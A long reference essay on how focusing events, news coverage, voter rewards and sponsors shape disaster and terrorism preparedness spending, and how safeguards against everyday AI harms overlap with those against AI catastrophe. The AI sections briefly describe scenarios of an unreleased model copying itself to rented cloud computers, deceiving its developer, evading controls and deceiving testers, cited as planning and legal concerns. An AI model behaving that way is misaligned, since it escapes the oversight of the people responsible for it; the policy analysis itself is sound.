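A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Officials may have known about the danger for years without a pressing reason to act. After the event, the public wants them to act, and anyone who already has a proposal can offer it as the answer. The chance to change policy lasts until other problems draw attention away.

Birkland treats the attacks of September 2001 as a focusing event that greatly changed the public's view of terrorism but added little information about the risk, since officials had long considered large attacks possible. That may understate what a reasonable official could learn. Suppose an official thought there was a 90 per cent probability that the yearly chance of a large attack was 1 in 100, and a 10 per cent probability that it was 1 in 10. Her estimate would be 1.9 per cent a year. After an attack, she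 should think the higher figure slightly more likely than not, which raises her estimate to about 5.7 per cent.

So the attacks could justify tripling an estimate of the risk. Terrorism funding rose eighteenfold by 2005, but that doesn't prove that Congress overreacted, because it may have been spending too little before.

Psychology can make the reaction stronger. People tend to think a danger more likely when they can easily recall an example, which psychologists call availability. They also particularly dread harms that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. Lundberg (2019) observes in *Addressing Terror in Homeland Security Policy* that terrorism often looks like a minor concern in risk analyses. He argues that these analyses undervalue the threat because they leave out fear, which defines terrorism. If an attack makes millions of people afraid to travel, that fear is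 a real harm, and some spending that looks excessive may be worthwhile. But publicity can also increase fear, so a programme's supporters could justify a larger budget by talking about the threat more.

Ordinary disaster damage doesn't seem to work as a focusing event. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied federal disaster spending in US counties over two decades and found that damage in a county did not significantly increase its preparedness spending.

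In January 2005 experts called flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect.

Katrina's effect on public opinion faded quickly, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for all of it. Birkland judged that the opportunity for major reform had closed little more than three years after the storm, as the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took over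 the national agenda.

### What reaches the news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. US television networks did not cover it, because a student had shot six classmates near Atlanta on the same day. The storm's victims received no US government relief. A year earlier the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, and its victims received US government relief.

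Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage causes relief. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because severe disasters get more of both coverage and relief. They therefore looked at two influences on coverage that had nothing to do with need: the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster.

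The study covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent of them. When the top three news items took up 2.4 extra minutes, a disaster's chance of news coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6.

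They also worked out how many extra deaths would offset a busy news period. In their estimates, each minute of news pressure lowers the probability of relief by 0.0078, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the death toll raises it by 0.0442. The busiest period in the sample had 9.77 minutes more news pressure than the quietest. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster in the busiest period would need a death toll higher by a factor of

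e^(0.0078 × 9.77 ÷ 0.0442) ≈ 5.6

News coverage made the most difference for disasters that made the news only when little else was happening. It raised their chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise (standard error 25 points). The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some would receive relief regardless of coverage and others never would.

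The networks preferred sudden disasters to slow ones, covering around 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage has to kill 38,920 people to get the same expected coverage as a volcanic disaster that kills one. News coverage therefore favours dramatic harms over gradual ones, but not necessarily rare harms over common ones, because a common harm can get plenty of coverage if it is sudden and makes good pictures.

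The networks' chance of covering a disaster also rose by about 7 percentage points when they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. If preparedness works the same way, attention to one kind of threat could lead to more attention to that kind.

But these findings concern quick decisions about disasters abroad, which most Americans know about only from the news. Budgets for domestic preparedness take much longer to write, and state officials and other interested groups follow them closely. So the study is good evidence that news can influence where money goes, but weaker evidence that it can keep money going to one threat for years.

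### What voters reward

Politicians may favour a threat because spending on it wins votes. Healy and Malhotra estimated whether the president's party did better in counties where the federal government had recently spent more on relief or preparedness. They used county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

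When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, as when the government compensated farmers for lost crops, and not when it went to local governments for work such as clearing debris.

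This pattern matters because preparedness appears to prevent more damage than it costs. Healy and Malhotra estimate that increasing preparedness spending by 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by 0.105 per cent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar spent therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in that term, or about $15 when later benefits are included, after allowing for interest and wear.

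The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $2 to $13 for the first term alone. The next dollar would also probably achieve less than the average one. They found no significant reduction in damage from spending meant to improve response, such as training firefighters, but they measured damage to property and crops, so their results would not include any lives that training saved.

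Healy and Malhotra compare relief with preparedness, not one hazard with another, so applying their results to capture requires a further inference. Frequent disasters regularly leave people in need of relief payments, which politicians can send before the next election. A catastrophe that has never happened gives politicians no one to send payments to. Voters are therefore likely to reward politicians more for responding to hazards like floods and storms. Witt told the Senate in 1996 that "disasters are political events", and these rewards could help explain why natural disasters dominated FEMA in the 1990s.

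That makes the surge in spending on terrorism preparedness harder to explain. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters notice airport security far more than most flood works, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Relief spending also didn't always help the party in power. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Katrina, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra think that early coverage of the failed response mattered more to voters than the money that came later.

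Their figures also suggest that terrorism displaced spending on natural hazards. Excluding grants to firefighters, federal preparedness spending fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. They attribute the fall to the new priority on terrorism.

Some of that fall may reflect how Healy and Malhotra counted. Their figure of $0.53 per person comes to about $155 million over three years, but Emergency Management Performance Grants alone received $180 million in fiscal 2004. DHS had taken over those grants by then, and Healy and Malhotra list them only under FEMA's old programme codes, so they probably missed some of the money and overstated the fall.

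### New programmes and old budgets

New programmes have an advantage over old ones because a politician who creates a programme can announce it, name it and take credit for it. Paying for an old programme's tenth year of maintenance gives her little to announce, even if that money would prevent more harm.

After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina arrived. Fading interest was probably not the only cause, since engineering and legal problems can also delay such projects.

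Terrorism programmes eventually lost their novelty as well. During the financial crisis, the online journal Cato Unbound published an essay observing that Americans were, for the moment, worried about foreclosures rather than terrorism. The National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), which represents state emergency managers, later had to defend the main terrorism grants. NEMA's *2020 Homeland Security Grant ROI Report* (2023) says that questions about the grants' effectiveness have undermined the federal commitment as years pass without another attack on the scale of September 11.

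NEMA's members benefit from the grants, but if no attack happens, observers can't easily tell whether the programme worked or was never needed. This is less of a problem for flood managers, who can point to a levee that held.

The terrorism grants shrank but survived long after public attention had moved on. In the Strategic National Stockpile, the cost of replacing expired products even favoured the established threats, anthrax and smallpox. Novelty therefore better explains how a threat gains funding than how it keeps it. Once a programme has contracts, staff and a regular place in the budget, it can survive with little public interest.

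### Sponsors and rivals

A threat with strong sponsors can hold on to money after the public loses interest. Birkland describes how defence and security contractors turned to homeland security after the Cold War. Many state and local governments also had reasons to support the terrorism grants, because a guaranteed minimum for each state spread money well beyond the likely targets. He and a colleague attribute changes after September 11 partly to "opportunistic federalism", in which each participant pursues its immediate interests with little regard for the system as a whole. They develop the argument in Birkland and Waterman's *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?*

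People who want action on a new threat still have to deal with those who already run policy. Each policy area has a fairly stable community of congressional committees, agencies and interest groups, which political scientists call a subsystem. *Widespread Policy Disruption* (May, Sapotichne and Workman, 2009) examined how, over 25 years, the threat of terrorism affected the policy areas that deal with public risks. It found that terrorism disrupted these areas selectively. The threat could gain policymakers' attention in several areas without producing more policymaking in all of them, and the creation of DHS changed agencies' involvement less than its size suggested.

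Centralising authority had limits too. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) argues that DHS's leaders concentrated decisions about terrorism at the top, which promised faster and firmer control. But senior officials can attend to only so many things at once, so they controlled less than the organisation chart implied.

FEMA is a disputed example of an established agency that kept a new threat from taking over its agenda. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) argues that FEMA largely kept its mission after September 11. The White House and FEMA's political leaders had told a team to redesign disaster response with counterterrorism as a priority, but the leaders changed course. Roberts credits the reputation FEMA had built in the 1990s by doing a few tasks well, drawing on a mature profession and helping politicians look effective.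 The FBI, by contrast, moved 518 agents from drug crimes to counterterrorism.

Roberts also compares FEMA with its predecessors. In 1948 the head of civil defence planning proposed an organisation that would respond to natural disasters as well as war. Nuclear attack soon became its main concern, and Roberts thinks those early agencies couldn't resist this shift because they had no strong reputation for handling disasters.

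Birkland sees a much weaker FEMA, one that lacked the political support to stay out of DHS as the FBI and CIA did. Roberts wrote before Katrina badly damaged the reputation he was explaining. His evidence includes interviews with 23 current or former senior FEMA staff, who had reason to think well of the agency.

Both accounts can be partly right, because they measure different things. FEMA kept responding to hurricanes, but DHS took away the grants FEMA had used to influence how states prepared. An agency's reputation may protect its own tasks without protecting the money that other organisations receive for the same hazard.

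### Influenza and Brexit in the United Kingdom

Familiar threats can also take over a shared agenda. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concentrated on influenza. It dealt mainly with managing the effects of a virus that had already spread, and included too little on how to stop a virus from spreading.

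Influenza had caused most recent pandemics, so it was a sensible place for planners to start. Their mistake was to treat the most likely case as representative of all the others. This explains the focus on influenza without appealing to public fear or electoral reward. Planners can make the same mistake with any broad category of threats, and it looks like good risk assessment until a different threat arrives.

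The inquiry also found that preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning, some of which had stopped. The smallpox vaccination campaign displaced staff time in US health departments in much the same way. A deadline can move people from one threat to another even when nobody has decided that one is worse. Leaving without a deal was a serious possibility with a set date, while pandemic planning had no deadline.

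Much of the delayed work was about influenza, so finishing it would have helped less against COVID-19 than the delay alone suggests. Still, plans for care homes or large numbers of deaths could have been useful in either kind of pandemic. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal exit had left officials much better informed about medicine supplies.

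### Five American cases compared

The table marks which causes were present in five US cases. "Visible benefits" means that voters could easily see what the spending did.

| Case | Sudden event | Visible benefits | New programme | Strong sponsor | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after 2001 | Yes | Some, such as airport security | Yes | Yes: White House, DHS, grant recipients | Most preparedness grants in 2025 still went to terrorism and physical security |
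| Hurricanes after 2005 | Yes | Mostly relief | Few | Some, in Congress and the states | About three years of high attention; never led the grants |
| Pandemic influenza after 2005 | Partly: bird flu abroad | Few | Yes, with separate funding | Yes: health agencies | Still received more than anthrax and smallpox in 2025 |
| Anthrax in the stockpile | Yes: letters in 2001 | Few | Yes | Yes: health officials and a main supplier | With smallpox, over half of purchases in 2025 |
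| Border enforcement in 2025 | No single event | Probably, to supporters | Partly: new minimums in old grants | Yes: president and DHS secretary | At least two grant years |

Only some of these are clear cases of capture. Border enforcement was guaranteed only 10 per cent of the main terrorism grants. Hurricanes dominated public attention after Katrina but did not take over the preparedness budget, although Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control.

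The hurricane case suggests that a sudden event isn't enough to change budgets for long, and the border enforcement case suggests that funding for a threat can grow without one. Funding lasted longest for threats that had both a sponsor and their own programme. This fits the evidence on maintenance, but the reasoning is partly circular, because any programme that has lasted 20 years will have recipients who defend it. It's hard to tell whether their support kept the programme going or developed because it lasted.

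Five cases are also too few to separate the causes, especially when some of the cases are connected. Terrorism and anthrax both rose on the agenda after the attacks of autumn 2001, so they are closer to one case than two.

A bigger problem is that each case was chosen because one threat dominated a shared agenda or seemed to. Suppose four out of five agendas taken over by one threat had a powerful sponsor. That would be evidence that sponsors matter if only one in five of the other agendas had one, but not if four in five did. A proper test would start with a list of shared agendas chosen before anyone knew what had happened to them.

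### Agendas that no threat took over

A few agendas absorbed a new threat without much upheaval. May, Sapotichne and Workman's *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization* (2009) examined which interest groups took part in policymaking in eight areas after September 11. It found little sign that newcomers pushed established groups aside, even though unclear responsibilities and changing rules gave reason to expect it. The paper's explanation is that policymakers wanted to reduce uncertainty, so they turned to the groups best able to help design and carry out solutions.

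That evidence covers who took part but not who got the money. A fire chiefs' association could keep its place at hearings while its members spent more of their time on terrorism. Budgets also offer some support, since funding for other research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases grew alongside the biodefence grants.

Local emergency departments may be the best American example of keeping a shared agenda. Most of those GAO interviewed kept planning for every hazard despite the terrorism grants. They had their own money and answered to residents who expected help with fires and floods. They also dealt with those emergencies often enough to notice if their response was getting worse, whereas few national agencies are reminded so regularly of the threats they neglect.

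## What protection against everyday AI harms also does against AI catastrophe

A regulator that spent its whole budget on fraud and unsafe chatbots could still make AI catastrophe less likely, if the same safeguards worked against both. In US emergency preparedness, GAO found this kind of overlap in every response capability but in no prevention capability. There is no comparable count for AI, and people who think the overlap is large have mostly argued from shared causes and methods.

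### The case for treating AI harms together

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many researchers define the field more narrowly, as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this excludes work on bias, misinformation and privacy for no good reason.

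One argument for addressing everyday AI harms and AI catastrophe together is that they have the same causes and remedies. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because the text it learned from contained both. Researchers also use much the same main technical methods against either kind of harm, including training models on human preferences, making them resistant to hostile inputs, and studying the computations inside them. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. For example, people could permanently lose political power through the same distortions of democracy that researchers already study.

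Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that it's much easier to test a safety method on a system that exists. Anyone who justifies such a test by its value against future catastrophes has to assume that the lessons will carry over to very different systems. They say this assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others, and they don't want people in the field to favour researchers who make it over others who run the same experiments.

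Catastrophes might lose priority in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it promised to reduce harm the most, though they suspect it wouldn't. But their broad field ranks projects purely by the harm they would prevent, so it beats a narrower one almost by definition. The Strategic National Stockpile had a broad mandate too, but its managers still bought mostly anthrax and smallpox products. It would be fairer to compare a narrow field with a broad one that faces the usual pressures from deadlines, sponsors and news coverage.

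In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) gave an early version of a different argument, that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. They borrow the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens our ability to respond to one, but is not necessarily one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers.

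They describe several ways that AI that existed in 2022 could contribute to catastrophe. Social media algorithms can increase polarisation, which makes legislators less willing to compromise on laws against serious dangers. Misinformation could persuade people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic worse than COVID-19. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Rivalry over AI could lead developers to neglect safety, and in the worst case could contribute to a nuclear war.

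Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this as a hypothesis and don't estimate the size of any effect, which makes it hard to use for setting priorities. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic this century, and misinformation raises the chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe from 10 to 12 per cent. Eliminating the misinformation would reduce the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, while making the pandemic a tenth less likely would reduce it by 0.06 points. But if misinformation raised the chance only from 10 to 10.5 per cent, eliminating it would reduce the total risk by 0.025 points, and preventing pandemics directly would be the better choice.

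The risk-factor argument also covers only some everyday harms. Misinformation, deepfakes and surveillance fit it fairly well. But a scam that empties a pensioner's bank account or a hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants has no obvious connection to a catastrophe. A government that protected people only from harms that might contribute to a catastrophe would have little reason to help the victims of such scams or discrimination.

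In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. He asks why people shouldn't care about both. He says regulators will have to deal with both, and that decisions made now may limit what they can do later. He accepts that money and time are scarce, but thinks this favours a "joined-up approach, to reduce the risk of inefficient specialisation". He doesn't say which kinds of specialisation are inefficient.

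His main principle is that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. This is a good reason to keep catastrophe on the agenda, but a government can't use it to decide how much of the budget catastrophe should get.

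### Planning for an AI emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommended that the US government plan for AI emergencies by drawing on its experience with terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks, where it also has to prepare without knowing how likely a threat is. China has gone further towards an all-hazards approach. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the country classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. For AI emergencies, a Chinese standards committee has adopted the four phases that the country uses for earthquakes and epidemics, from prevention to reconstruction.

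The most detailed proposal, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), adapts the method DHS used to derive its 36 capabilities. In one of its examples, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners would have to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to shut the model down.

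They tried to avoid a bias like the one towards terrorism in the US planning scenarios. Within each class of threat, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. This produced 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyber attacks. For each capability, they then asked whether it would apply in a scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have.

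Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. That is encouraging for shared capacity, but the results are preliminary because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. All the scenarios were also severe, so the results show overlap among different AI crises, but not whether an office that handles chatbot complaints would be useful in any of them.

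### Which functions are shared

The table sorts nine functions of AI governance by how much the same work protects against both kinds of harm. The sorting is this reference's judgement, based on reasoning rather than measurement. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

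| Function | Placement | What serves both | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Shared | Staff who can read a system's logs and question its developer | Experts in a particular threat, such as biological weapons |
| Whistleblower protection | Shared | A ban on retaliation, whatever the employee reveals | Little, unless the law covers only certain risks |
| Incident reporting | Partly shared | A common channel, form and legal duty | Complaints describe past harm, but preventing a catastrophe requires early warnings |
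| Outside audits | Partly shared | Independent access to records and staff | Tests for bias differ from tests for loss of control |
| Liability | Partly shared | A financial reason to prevent harm | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Powers to halt a deployment | Partly shared | An order to withdraw a product | It may not reach copied models or those used only inside a company |
| Alignment research | Partly shared | Making systems follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors |
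| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Specific | Some tools and testing skills | A test of help with biological weapons says nothing about discrimination |
| Security of model weights | Specific | Some protection of customers' data | Most everyday harm comes from systems that people can already use |

Liability protects less well against AI catastrophe than against everyday harms because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion could easily compensate someone who lost $10,000 to fraud. But if it caused a loss of $1 trillion, its victims could recover at most a tenth of that, so it has too little reason to prevent such a loss.

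Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably move alignment research up to "shared", since they think its methods work for any kind of harm. But they note that many researchers expect behavioural tests to be insufficient as systems act more independently, partly because a system might deceive its testers. We may learn little about how to supervise such a system from a method that stops today's chatbots from insulting people.

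Some tests for dangerous capabilities are also borderline, because they have some value against everyday harms. For example, a model that can break into computer networks could help an ordinary thief as well as cause a catastrophe. Work on both kinds of harm draws on the same technical staff, but an engineer investigating a biased benefits system isn't available for other work that week, just as the nurses in the smallpox campaign weren't.

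### What the laws already share

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to using one instrument for both kinds of harm. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, it defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
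- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A company could therefore have the same duty to report a recruitment system that illegally rejected women and a control system that disabled a power station. The deadline is two days for harm to infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. But the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

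The Act has a separate reporting duty for the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Even for systems under the main duty, some providers now report directly to the EU's AI Office while others still report through member states, after a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Mengesha and colleagues say the main reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the Act's other duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty may therefore have little practical effect until those other duties apply.

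Three US states have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and all three laws follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's law, SB 53, is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect in January 2027.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

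- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law also covers some events well short of a catastrophe, because two of the kinds of incident it lists require only one injury, but it doesn't cover ordinary fraud and discrimination. States have been considering separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*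 (2025).

So under the US laws, the main thing shared across hazards is the office that receives the reports. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose 2025 legislative report lists SB 53 among laws on wildfires and emergency alerts. An earlier version of the bill would have sent them to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois developers will report to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

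Illinois has also gone furthest on outside audits. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor each year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditors will check compliance with a law about catastrophic risk. They could look for discrimination during the same visit, but the law gives them no reason to.

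Some shared instruments also reveal less than they could. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended collecting reports from developers and users so that government and industry could learn from them. Members of the public can report incidents under SB 53, but nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, according to CalMatters (2025). Legislators may receive copies with trade secrets removed, and the emergency office will start publishing summaries in 2027.

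Elsewhere, there is often no reporting duty to share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, and 78 of them record that no rule exists. The study found 44 provisions in the United Kingdom across the four areas of AI governance it examined, but only two dealt with incident reporting.

### Preventing a catastrophe may need the least shared measures

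Critics can reasonably object that the shared functions are the easy part. The two functions in the table that are not shared are both ways of preventing a catastrophe, much as prevention was the part of terrorism preparedness that was specific to terrorism.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues supports the objection. They found that mobilising institutions could change the outcome of a crisis in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system could do so in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. Containment, the ability to cut off the computers, models, deployments and infrastructure involved, was also the only capability they found that existential scenarios needed and other catastrophes did not.

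Containment would be useless without the shared capabilities, because somebody has to detect the problem and have the authority to act, but those capabilities would be equally useless without containment. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once.

Suppose a response needs 12 capabilities, and each works or fails independently. If nine shared ones each have a 95 per cent chance of working and three containment ones each have a 20 per cent chance, the whole response succeeds with probability

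0.95⁹ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.5%

Raising the three other capabilities to 95 per cent would bring the total to 54 per cent, while perfecting the nine shared ones would bring it only to 0.8 per cent. The spending rule for floods and attacks relies on general capacity having some value by itself, so it doesn't work when one missing capability makes the rest worthless.

In a real emergency, a partial response can usually still limit the damage. But a government that relied on its consumer protection office to handle an AI catastrophe would probably lack the capabilities that matter most. The government would have to fund containment separately, even if the same office managed it.

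### Complaints and fast emergencies

A body designed for complaints may also be too slow for an emergency. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 reports a year, which is as many as it can process, and a scandal doubles that number. After six months it has a backlog of 5,000 reports. If it reads them in order, it will take another six months to reach a warning that arrives then, even one that a model is evading its developer's controls. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting duties would increase the burden on authorities, especially if staff have to review each report by hand.

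Legislators have partly dealt with this by setting shorter deadlines for urgent cases. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents but 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A regulator can also read the urgent reports first. This works only if the developer recognises the danger, and the deadline doesn't ensure that anyone responds to the report.

Mengesha and colleagues object that the European, California and New York laws all rely on the recipient of an incident report to work out the cause, contain the incident and repair the damage, but do not specify how. California requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the section of the law published by CounselStack. An emergency manager could learn from such a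 report that something had gone wrong, but not how to stop it. In the pilot, governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time.

An emergency body still has good reason to do everyday work, as Nigeria's polio staff did before Ebola arrived. An AI emergency team with nothing to do between catastrophes could lose its skills, its contacts at AI companies and eventually its budget. Handling complaints would keep some of those skills in use. The team would also need rules for dropping that work in an emergency, and regular exercises for tasks that handling complaints doesn't involve.

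Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive preparations: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and checking whether officials have working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both could also help with a large fraud or a faulty medical AI system.

### What frequent harms can teach

Regulators who learn mainly from common incidents may draw the wrong lessons about unprecedented ones. If none of 3,000 reported incidents was catastrophic, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such incidents are. But this estimate applies to future incidents only if they involve similar systems used in similar ways, and people who worry about AI catastrophe expect both the systems and their uses to change. Price also notes that nobody can learn by trial and error from a novel risk. British pandemic planners made a related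 mistake by concentrating on influenza.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about testability is a partial answer. Researchers who study imaginary systems can be wrong too, and may not find out for years. Experiments on real systems at least let researchers correct some mistakes, and present systems may turn out to resemble future ones in the ways that matter. The sensible response is to ask whether each method would still work on a system that was more capable or trying to deceive its overseers.

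Everyday incident reporting could be more useful against catastrophe if it included near misses, since the early signs of a disaster may appear in events that hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues say that mature high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. Users and employees may therefore notice problems that a developer's software misses.

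California's reporting duty covers some early signs, because a model that deceives its developer can be reportable before it has hurt anyone. The European definition would generally exclude such an event. A database built on the European definition could hold thousands of entries about discrimination and injuries but none about a model that tried and failed to escape its developer's control.

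## Which AI harms win attention and money when all share one agenda

Safeguards against everyday AI harms only partly overlap with safeguards against AI catastrophe, so people who work on one have reason to fear losing attention and money to the other. Critics of the AI industry complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People who worry about catastrophe tend to fear the reverse. Survey experiments have tested the critics' complaint, while the evidence on the opposite fear comes mostly from counts of laws.

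### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The *Nature* editorial that Price answered in 2023 made the best-known version of the complaint, arguing that doomsday talk encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

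Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the complaint as a formal argument. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, which together distract from present harms:

- hype and investment increase
- technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
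- politicians write laws about future AI.

For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives have long been influential in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so at least one large company responded to a present harm. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

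Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the complaint is "largely unsupported", but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about existential risk might expect to achieve nothing.

One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Their conclusion also relies partly on evidence that attention to present harms held steady or grew. That evidence rules out a collapse in attention, but attention to bias might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Shiffman faced the same difficulty when he studied aid for HIV.

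### What happened when people read about extinction

An experiment can deal with that difficulty by showing extinction stories to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 participants in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

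Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

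If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, their readers should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the main differences from the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
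| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
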